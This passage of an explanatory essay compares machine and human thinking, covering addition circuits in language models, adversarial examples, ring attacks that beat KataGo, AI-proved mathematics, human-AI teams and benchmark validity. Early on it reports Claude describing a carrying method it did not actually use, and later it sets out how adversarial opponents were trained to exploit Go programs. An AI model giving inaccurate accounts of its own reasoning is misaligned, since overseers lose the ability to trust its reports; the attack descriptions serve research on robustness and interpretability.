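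When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before, with no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attributed this mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating human-written explanations, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate.

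Neither path is very alien on its own, since people also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and they also estimate. Doing both at once and using the estimate in place of the carry seems unusual. The model also uses its addition features where a person might not notice a sum. The feature for 6 + 9 became active when the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the arithmetic, because the researchers changed the original model and not just their substitute for it.

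Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. Even those explanations leave out most of what the model does.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how models store numbers. They studied three older or smaller models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three, the numbers lie along a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with a set of circles. Larger numbers lie further along the line. The circles work like clock dials, with the numbers returning to the start every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps.

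To add two numbers, a model combines their positions on each dial, much as a clock hand that moves on 3 hours and then 4 has moved on 7. For 36 + 59, the dials work out as follows:

| Numbers per full turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
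| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The other dials are still useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last one, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the ten-number dial they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much harder to misread. Using a large dial for the size and small dials for the last digit would divide the work much as Claude's two paths do. The straight line helps with sums above 99, since 19 and 119 share a position on every dial.

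To check that the models use this pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model a sum, such as 20 + 59, and replaced its internal record of the first number with a helix calculated for another number, such as 36. In GPT-J, this pushed the model towards the answer to 36 + 59 almost as strongly as copying in the model's own record of 36 did (7.21 against 8.34 on their scale). A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

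In GPT-J, the middle layers of the network build the helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the building step uses a standard trigonometric identity:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the angles of the two numbers on one dial. For the ten-number dial, the right-hand side is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°, as expected. But the researchers could not find this calculation inside the model, so the central step remains a guess. The helix also explains less of what GPT-J does when it divides by 5 or multiplies by 1.5, and it explains addition less well in Llama than in the other two models.

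Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal notation has the same structure as this very foreign-sounding method. The units digit repeats every ten numbers and the last two digits every hundred. The method does not make a model superhuman. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of these two-digit sums right, Pythia 77.2 percent and Llama 98 percent.

### Models that do carry

Other models learn something closer to the schoolbook method that Claude wrongly described itself as using for 36 + 59. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) examines small networks that add five-digit numbers and finds separate steps for making a carry, using it, and passing a further carry to the next column. These networks write the highest digit first, the reverse of what children learn, and they master the high digits more slowly because those depend on carries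 from lower digits. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that when language models add several numbers, their internal patterns for each digit of the answer divide into strands according to the incoming carry.

The mistakes AI models make on long sums also look human. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025 and found that they all did badly once the numbers were long enough. Some errors came from lining up digits in the wrong columns, and others from carrying wrongly in borderline cases, such as carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. Together, these two mistakes accounted for 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

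The carrying errors behave like independent slips, much as a tired clerk's would. If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability $p$, its chance of getting all $n$ right is $(1-p)^n$. A model with a 1 percent error rate would get all the carries right in a sum with 50 borderline carries about 60 percent of the time.

Models probably misalign digits for a different reason than people do. Models read text in chunks, and a chunk may contain several digits. *AI-rithmetic* finds that misalignments often rise and fall in a regular cycle as the numbers get longer, which the chunks may explain. People misalign columns because of bad handwriting or lapses of attention, though the mistake on the page would look the same.

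### What image classifiers respond to

Image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture, can make mistakes that look strange to people. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed so slightly that people don't notice, but the classifier now gets it badly wrong and might call an obvious dog a cat. Critics have often taken such errors as proof that classifiers never learned what a dog is.

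Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed a different explanation. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. For a choice between two labels, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all pictures. A useful feature is also robust if it still agrees, on average, after an opponent has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to every picture:

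$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\,] > 0$$

Pointed ears are a useful and robust feature for telling cats from dogs, since nobody can remove them from an image without a visible change. A faint texture that scores +0.1 on typical cats and −0.1 on typical dogs is also useful, but it is not robust if an invisible change to the image can move the score by 0.5. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both kinds of feature, because both help it get the right answer.

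The main experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to recognise real objects:

1. Take a picture of a dog and choose a wrong label for it, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture invisibly until an existing classifier calls it a cat.
3. File the picture under "cat", although it still looks like a dog to any person.
4. Do the same for the whole training set, so that the labels look wrong throughout.
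5. Train a new classifier on these pictures, then test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

A person who learned from such a collection would learn nonsense. The new classifiers did far better than that. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary test pictures from two collections, CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
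|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Switched by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. A fixed rule might relabel every dog as a "cat" and every cat as a "frog". A classifier that had learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and score close to zero, well below the 10 percent expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The actual classifier scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned from the invisible alterations, which must contain information that is true of real dogs and cats.

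This explains why the errors look absurd. The altered picture contains usually reliable evidence for "cat" that the classifier detects and we don't, so we see a plain dog and a ridiculous answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that people lack general intelligence. The comparison holds up quite well. Illusions work on nearly everyone because people have similar visual systems, and Ilyas and colleagues found that alterations made for one classifier often fool others that learn similar features.

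### What later work has changed

The experiment's results have held up better than the explanation for them. One complication is that people can detect some of what classifiers respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes tests in which people saw adversarial images and picked the label they thought a computer would give. They did much better than chance on most of the images.

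Gorton and Lewis (2025) pose a larger challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They note that researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples, and propose superposition as an explanation. Superposition is a way for a network to store more features than it has neurons, by overlapping their patterns of activity. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary pictures, because few features are active at once. But an attacker can raise many features slightly at the same time. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, "cat" rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5, although each feature adds only 0.005.

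Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly, but the result fitted their theory. Superposition is therefore probably one cause of adversarial examples, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause in real classifiers.

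A classifier's errors are equally strange to us on both explanations, but the explanations differ on how closely its internal workings resemble ours. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier relies on evidence that people don't use. If superposition is the main cause of the errors, the classifier may be using ears and fur much as we do, but storing them in a way that lets faint disturbances add up. Gorton and Lewis can also account for the mislabelled pictures. On their view, the invisible alterations carry traces of the first network's useful features, and the second network learns from these traces.

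### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a clearer example because its rules are fixed and everyone agrees on who won. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and they capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead, with a search through possible sequences of moves.

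In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second opponent, which exploited a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

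| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. It still lost most of the games when it searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

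The opponent that beats KataGo is a poor player in general. *Human games*, a page of game records from the same project, shows it losing to a Go novice, one of the researchers, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. KataGo would easily beat that novice, so a single scale of Go strength cannot represent all three results.

People can also copy the trick. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* reports that Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and another of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult". According to Wang and colleagues, Pelrine even beat a KataGo program that started with nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

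The computer opponent had trained only against KataGo and had learned habits that worked on it. It won just 6.1 percent of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 percent against a third, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine studied the opponent's games, worked out what was wrong with the way these programs judge a ring, and used that to beat Leela Zero as well.

### Why the ring is hard to fix

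KataGo's developer, David Wu, gave a likely cause in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion started by RobertJasiek. The network passes information about whether stones are safe from point to point across the board. When Wu made small edits to positions, the big misjudgement appeared only when he added the connection that closed a group into a ring. The signal may travel round the ring, causing the network to count the same evidence of safety twice. Wu said the general explanation was "definitely" not proven.

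Since late 2022, KataGo has started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 percent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs and beat all of them with newly trained opponents:

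- **More practice with rings.** A new opponent won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, which was searching 65,536 positions per move. Another beat the December 2023 network 91 percent of the time at 512 positions, using an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The last attacker still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 positions. A fresh attacker won 81 percent at 512 positions, although *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, gives its win rate at 4,096 as only 4 percent.
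- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's usual design with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. It also lost to ring attacks.

The third result counts against Wu's explanation, or at least shows that it is incomplete, because a vision transformer need not pass information along one step at a time. *Vision transformer*, another page from the project, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, all built on the older design. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself may never face a ring attack, since neither side has learned to carry one out.

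Some of these numbers are encouraging. Search and extra practice made the attacks require more computation, and networks newer than May 2024 may do better. But the way the repairs failed is good evidence that the programs work differently from people internally. The new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring, with a different size or a different group inside. Tseng and colleagues say that people find every variation about equally easy to handle. The programs had to learn them almost one by one, as though they had memorised examples of dangerous rings without learning the general idea.

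The contest was not quite fair, though. According to TechSpot, KataGo's opponent could practise against a frozen copy of it for more than a million games. No human champion has faced an attacker with that advantage, and a thorough enough search might find strange weaknesses in people too. A person would also become suspicious after losing two or three rings, while KataGo keeps no memory of earlier games.

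### Where machines and people look alike

Some recent studies find more similarity between people and machines than these cases suggest. In *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar Between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave seven kinds of problem to people and to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They measured how long people took to answer and counted the fragments of text in the models' reasoning. Problems that took people longer also tended to make the models write more, both within each kind of problem and between kinds. Arithmetic took among the least time and text, and the ARC puzzles took the most.

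This similarity in timing is a kind of outward familiarity, but it goes further than matching answers, because nobody had trained the models to take as long as people do. It is still weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because different methods can slow down on the same problems. Long multiplication and repeated addition, for example, both take longer when the numbers are bigger. The models had also learned from a great deal of human writing, which includes people working through problems step by step.

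Centaur is a more ambitious attempt to imitate human behavior. Marcel Binz and colleagues described it in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They further trained a version of Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, such as gambling games and memory tests. Centaur then predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, and in almost every experiment it predicted them better than the models psychologists had designed for that task. It also predicted choices well in some altered experiments, including one that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

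Centaur's ability to predict people's choices is an outward similarity almost by definition, since it was trained to choose as people do. Binz and colleagues also offered some evidence of inward similarity. Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than the original Llama's did, although Centaur had never trained on brain data. But two systems that represent the same facts about a task could match in this way even if they used those facts differently.

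Critics have looked for cases where Centaur behaves differently from people. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a short-term memory test in which people usually recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with an instruction to always choose the same option. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often continued to predict the choices people had made under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the data and not on understanding the task.

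These failures undermine the claim that Centaur captures how people decide, though it may still be useful for predicting what they will do in ordinary experiments. Centaur has no trouble with 256 digits in a memory test, so it lacks the limit on human memory that psychologists wanted to explain.

### Method, mistakes and speed

We can test whether a machine uses a different method from people, or only works faster, by imagining a person with unlimited time, paper and patience. If that person could do what the machine does without learning a new technique, the machine's only advantages are speed and memory.

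Much of what Kelly admired falls into this group. A typical pocket calculator adds decimal digits column by column and carries, as children do, except that it codes each digit in binary. KataGo's search is similar in kind to a player thinking "if I go there, she goes here", but repeated thousands or millions of times. Centaur's recall of 256 digits is a feat of memory that anyone could match by writing the digits down.

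The addition studies show that machines and people add by different mechanisms, at least for short sums in a few models, but the mistakes the machine's mechanism would produce could look like a child's. Image classifiers make errors that are clearly unlike ours, but researchers still dispute whether the classifiers use different evidence or store the same evidence differently. The Go programs differ from people in both mechanism and errors, since they make a blunder that a novice can learn to avoid and then fail to learn the general lesson from thousands of examples.

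Kelly's artificial smartness combines focus with strangeness, but the two don't reliably go together. KataGo is both narrow and strange, while a calculator is even narrower but adds in a more human way than Claude, a general-purpose model that can also explain carrying to a child.

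## Is it an advantage that machines think differently?

It is sometimes an advantage that machines think differently. In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, although many of the proofs extend human methods and only some seem alien to experts. Experts can also learn from machines that outperform them. But a person and a machine working together do worse on average than the better of the two would alone, probably because it is hard to know which to trust when they disagree.

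In 2015 Kelly wrote that the most important thing about thinking machines is that "they will think different", which he considered a source of innovation and wealth. He expected that some problems would need hundreds of different species of mind. His claim is too vague to test directly, but it implies three things that researchers can test: machines should find things that people miss, people should be able to learn from the machines, and the two together should do better than either alone.

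### Finding what people miss

Famous open problems in mathematics are a good test of the first claim, because many able people have already tried to solve them.

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a small fixed positive number.

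Erdős's grid is effectively a piece of a simple number system. The obvious way to improve on it is to take larger and larger pieces of one richer number system. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the mathematician Will Sawin explained that this only leads back to Erdős's result. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step.

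*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) discusses why people had missed the disproof. Thomas Bloom thinks a mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think the old grid was worth generalising, and know a specialised branch of number theory. Many mathematicians meet one of these conditions, but if one in ten met each of them, independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom credits the model with superhuman patience and a very wide knowledge of technical tools.

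Timothy Gowers, another contributor, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which had never occurred to Gowers. Another would be to try a sequence of increasingly rich number systems. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, because many of the ideas were already in the literature. On this account, the model's advantage was mostly time and knowledge, which a patient enough person could also have had.

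Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, since a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. There was less reason for relief by October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems across most areas of mathematics, so it was one very broad system rather than the hundreds of species of mind that Kelly describes.

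### Alien methods and familiar ones

The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of what computers can do efficiently. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. For example, a rule might require one town on a map to be two steps further round a colour wheel than its neighbour. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because choosing a colour for one town fixes the colours of all the towns linked to it. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes much harder when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. With enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where 99 percent of the rules can hold at once from one where only 1 percent can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

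Proofs in this area often use a code, which spreads an answer over a long string so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness". She also thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, which would show that the strange one isn't necessary.

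*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) gives some idea of how common such departures are. Xie used AI to read the papers on 38 of the 372 problems, identify the main device in each proof and search for earlier versions of it. Xie gives no totals, but the tables label 11 of the devices simply "new", nine "combination" and one "incremental", and give mixed or qualified verdicts on the other 17. The Unique Games device is one of the 11, though it works partly because an existing human theorem applies to it unchanged.

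These labels are provisional, because Xie chose famous problems and "new" means only that the search found no precedent. A new device is also not necessarily alien, since human mathematicians invent them too. One recurring pattern was to apply an established theorem in a field where nobody had used it. For example, a 1983 result about functions helped to settle a question about an infinite group. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the largest human ones.

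Other experts describe AI proofs that extend human work:

- Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses a proof about how quickly the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. It begins where Yuen's own 2016 paper stopped, then uses techniques that Yuen thinks specialists in other fields probably know.
- Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that with "ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".
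- Leech and colleagues discuss a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The paper presents its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving this result without also getting the full hypothesis.

Calegari's comment shows that a result can be very surprising even if the method isn't. The first claim, that machines find what people miss, therefore holds up well in mathematics, but Kelly's explanation for it holds up only in part. Alien thinking seems to be the reason in some cases, but in many others ten people like Balaban could have found the same results.

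### Learning from machines

Chess gives some evidence that people can learn from a machine's unfamiliar ideas. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in its internal activity that influenced its moves. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another network and that did not appear in human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on a further set of positions.

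Four people is a very small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Solving selected positions is also easier than using a concept in a real game. The researchers discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to a network, so we can't tell from the result how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choices. Professionals began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with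 better play.

An AI program did the marking, so a player who memorised AI moves would score well without understanding them. The study also does not show whether players improved because the programs think differently or because they play better than humans. A superhuman teacher that thought exactly like the players might have helped them just as much. The rise in new moves is some evidence that the difference in thinking mattered, because it suggests that the programs helped players abandon habits they had learned from each other.

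Mathematicians have had less time to learn from AI, but they have started. The Komlós conjecture states that if you add up arrows of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, you can always reverse some of them so that the total stays within a fixed distance of zero along every axis. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what followed the first proof, by AI. Akbas and Sra, also with AI's help, lowered the fixed distance from about 7.5 to about 6.9. Bandeira then simplified the proof, removing much of its heavy machinery, and Karingula and Lovett found a more elementary one. People also improved the unit distance result substantially within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

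Checking a proof is not enough to learn from it. Yuen expected to be able to check the quantum proof in an afternoon without learning why anyone would have thought of the approach. This also happens with human proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow remembers spending many hours as a student checking every step of a handwritten proof, then having nothing to say when his adviser asked for the intuition. He understood the result only years later, after helping to write a different proof of it. Some of what looks alien in machine proofs may therefore be ordinary mathematics that nobody has explained well yet.

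### Two judges

The argument for teamwork is that a machine that thinks differently from us should make a better second judge, because one that thinks like us would tend to repeat our mistakes. Suppose two judges decide the same yes-or-no cases, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If they make their mistakes on the same cases, both are wrong 10 percent of the time, and the second judge adds nothing. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

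But the team's error rate is 1 percent only if somebody always picks the right judge when the two disagree. Independent judges disagree on 18 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.9 for each of them). If they settle these by tossing a coin, they get half of them wrong, which is 9 percent of all cases. Adding the 1 percent where both are wrong gives 10 percent, exactly what one judge would have achieved alone. In general:

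$$\text{team error} = b + d\,(1-q)$$

Here $b$ is the share of cases where both judges are wrong, $d$ is the share where they disagree, and $q$ is the chance of picking the right judge when they do.

It is harder still to gain from teamwork when one judge is much better. Suppose that a person is wrong 20 percent of the time and a machine 5 percent, again independently. They are both wrong in 1 percent of cases and disagree in 23 percent. The table shows the team's error rate:

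| How the team settles disagreements | Both judges wrong 10% of the time | Person wrong 20%, machine wrong 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 10% | 12.5% |
| Pick the right judge 80% of the time | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| Always follow the machine | 10% | 5% |
| Always pick the right judge | 1% | 1% |

In the last column, a person who chooses correctly in four out of five disagreements still does slightly worse than the machine alone. The machine is right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, so the person has to choose correctly more than 83 percent of the time for the team to beat it. Where the judges are equally accurate, adding a third independent one would help, because a majority vote would be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time and nobody would have to decide whom to trust.

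### How teams do in experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), with a confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.39. Teams gained when the people were better at the task than the AI and lost when the AI was better.

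Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, this time by 0.35. The second comparison used only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this second difference to 0.20.

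The two-judge arithmetic probably explains the loss. Someone who is good at a task can often tell when the machine is wrong, and so picks the right answer more often. People who are worse at the task than the machine tend to reject good advice as well as bad, so the team does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone. This also explains why the newer analysis found that AI improved people's results more when the AI was the stronger of the two. Weak performers can gain a lot from a strong machine, even if they reject some of its good advice.

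There are reasons to treat the averages with caution. Researchers pick the "better of the two" after seeing the results, so its score probably reflects some luck, whereas a hospital has to choose in advance. The experiments also varied enormously. They tested teamwork as people currently practise it, and they don't show how far the machines' mistakes differed from people's or whether machines that think less like people would make better partners.

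Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. They call this finding exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. But the finding makes sense, because a team that divides the work has fewer disagreements to settle. The mathematicians who simplify AI proofs work in a similar way. The machine finds an argument, then people make it shorter and clearer.

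### The cost of being different

To know when to trust a partner, you need some idea of when they will be wrong. With another person, you can often guess from your own experience, because a case that confuses you will probably confuse your colleague too. This doesn't work as well for a machine that fails in unfamiliar ways. One example is KataGo's misplaced confidence in the Go games it lost to ring attacks. A doctor who has watched a program get 500 difficult cases right would naturally trust it with an easy one, but the program might get that one wrong.

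The less a machine's mistakes resemble ours, the more useful it is as a second judge, because there are fewer cases that we both get wrong. But we are also likely to be worse at recognising its mistakes when we disagree. Machines also make some of the same mistakes people do. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

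Unfamiliar reasons are also hard to check. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI's help. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he couldn't point to a specific flaw in several of the papers in his field because they were too vague to amount to proofs. Bad writing is part of the problem, and a company could fix that, but length is a problem too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, which no person could read.

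Mathematicians can accept a proof like this because they have Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks every logical step. The check works even if the proof is unnatural or unfamiliar. The five physicists who reviewed the Yang–Mills proof don't claim to fully understand its 1,147 pages. They confirmed that the Lean code was about the right problem, and Lean checked the logic.

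People still have to do that first part, and it can go wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared OpenAI's written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about fluid flow, with its Lean version and found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, so the result is probably correct. But anyone who studied the written solution to learn why the result is true would have studied a different argument from the one Lean checked.

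Most fields have nothing like Lean. If a medical program recommends an operation for reasons no doctor can follow, the patient's doctor can check the program's track record or order another test, but can't have a computer verify the reasoning. An alien way of thinking is therefore most useful where answers are hard to find but easy to check. Mathematics is close to the ideal case, so this way of thinking would probably be less useful in a hospital or a court than machines' mathematical successes in 2026 suggest.

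### Machines designed as complements

Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant and academic, wants machines to be designed to think differently from people. In *The Re-Conception of AI*, Clarke (2022) argues that society gains very little from machines that think like people, since there are already 8 billion people. He proposes "complementary artefact intelligence", which would do intellectual work that people do badly or can't do at all. It would be part of a system that includes people, and would have good interfaces to both people and other machines. The aim is "augmented intelligence", a combination of person and machine that is "different from, and superior to, either working alone".

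Kelly similarly values machines for thinking what people can't, but Clarke also wants the difference to be useful to the people who work with them. The requirement for good interfaces matters because the two-judge arithmetic depends on people being able to tell when the machine is right. By Clarke's definition, though, the average team in the experiments did not achieve augmented intelligence, because it did worse than its better member.

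Clarke also wants machines to support decisions rather than make them, with exceptions such as high-speed factory control. But a machine that only advises leaves the person to settle every disagreement, and teams seem to lose performance at this step when the machine is better at the task. Clarke's first requirement suggests a more promising arrangement, in which the machine takes over the parts of a job that people do badly and people keep the rest. He also wants to keep people involved because designers tend to think only of a system's users and forget the other people it affects. An accuracy score would not show whether a team had served those people well.

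## What does a test score show about what a system can do?

A test score shows how a system did on particular questions under particular conditions. To infer from the score what the system can do, you have to assume that the questions were new to it, marked correctly and typical of the task, and that the task requires the ability in the test's name. Any of these assumptions can be wrong, which can make a system look better or worse than it is. Narrow tests avoid only some of these problems. Kelly wanted smartness to be measurable, but the tasks that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to train on, so scores may rise faster than unmeasured competence.

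### From a score to an ability

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that can't be observed directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to language models by dividing each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a maths benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is how often the model's answer exactly matches the key. The score comes from the metric, but people usually want to use it to make a claim about the phenomenon.

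Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced a language-model benchmark. A team of 29 experts then reviewed these:

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
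| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8 percent) were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The percentages are rough because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. Benchmarks may have improved since 2024, but more recent reviews are not very reassuring. In October 2026, Epoch AI published ratings of one benchmark as "Verified" and three as "Flawed". It did not have enough published information to judge four others.

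### How each step can fail

A test score may overstate a model's ability because the questions leaked into its training data. Suppose that a model can solve 60 percent of a test's questions without having seen the answers, and that a random 30 percent of the questions appeared with their answers in its training data. It gets the 60 percent right anyway, plus 30 percent of the remaining 40 percent, and scores 72 percent. One way to detect leaked questions is to change details that shouldn't matter. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted models' scores drastically.

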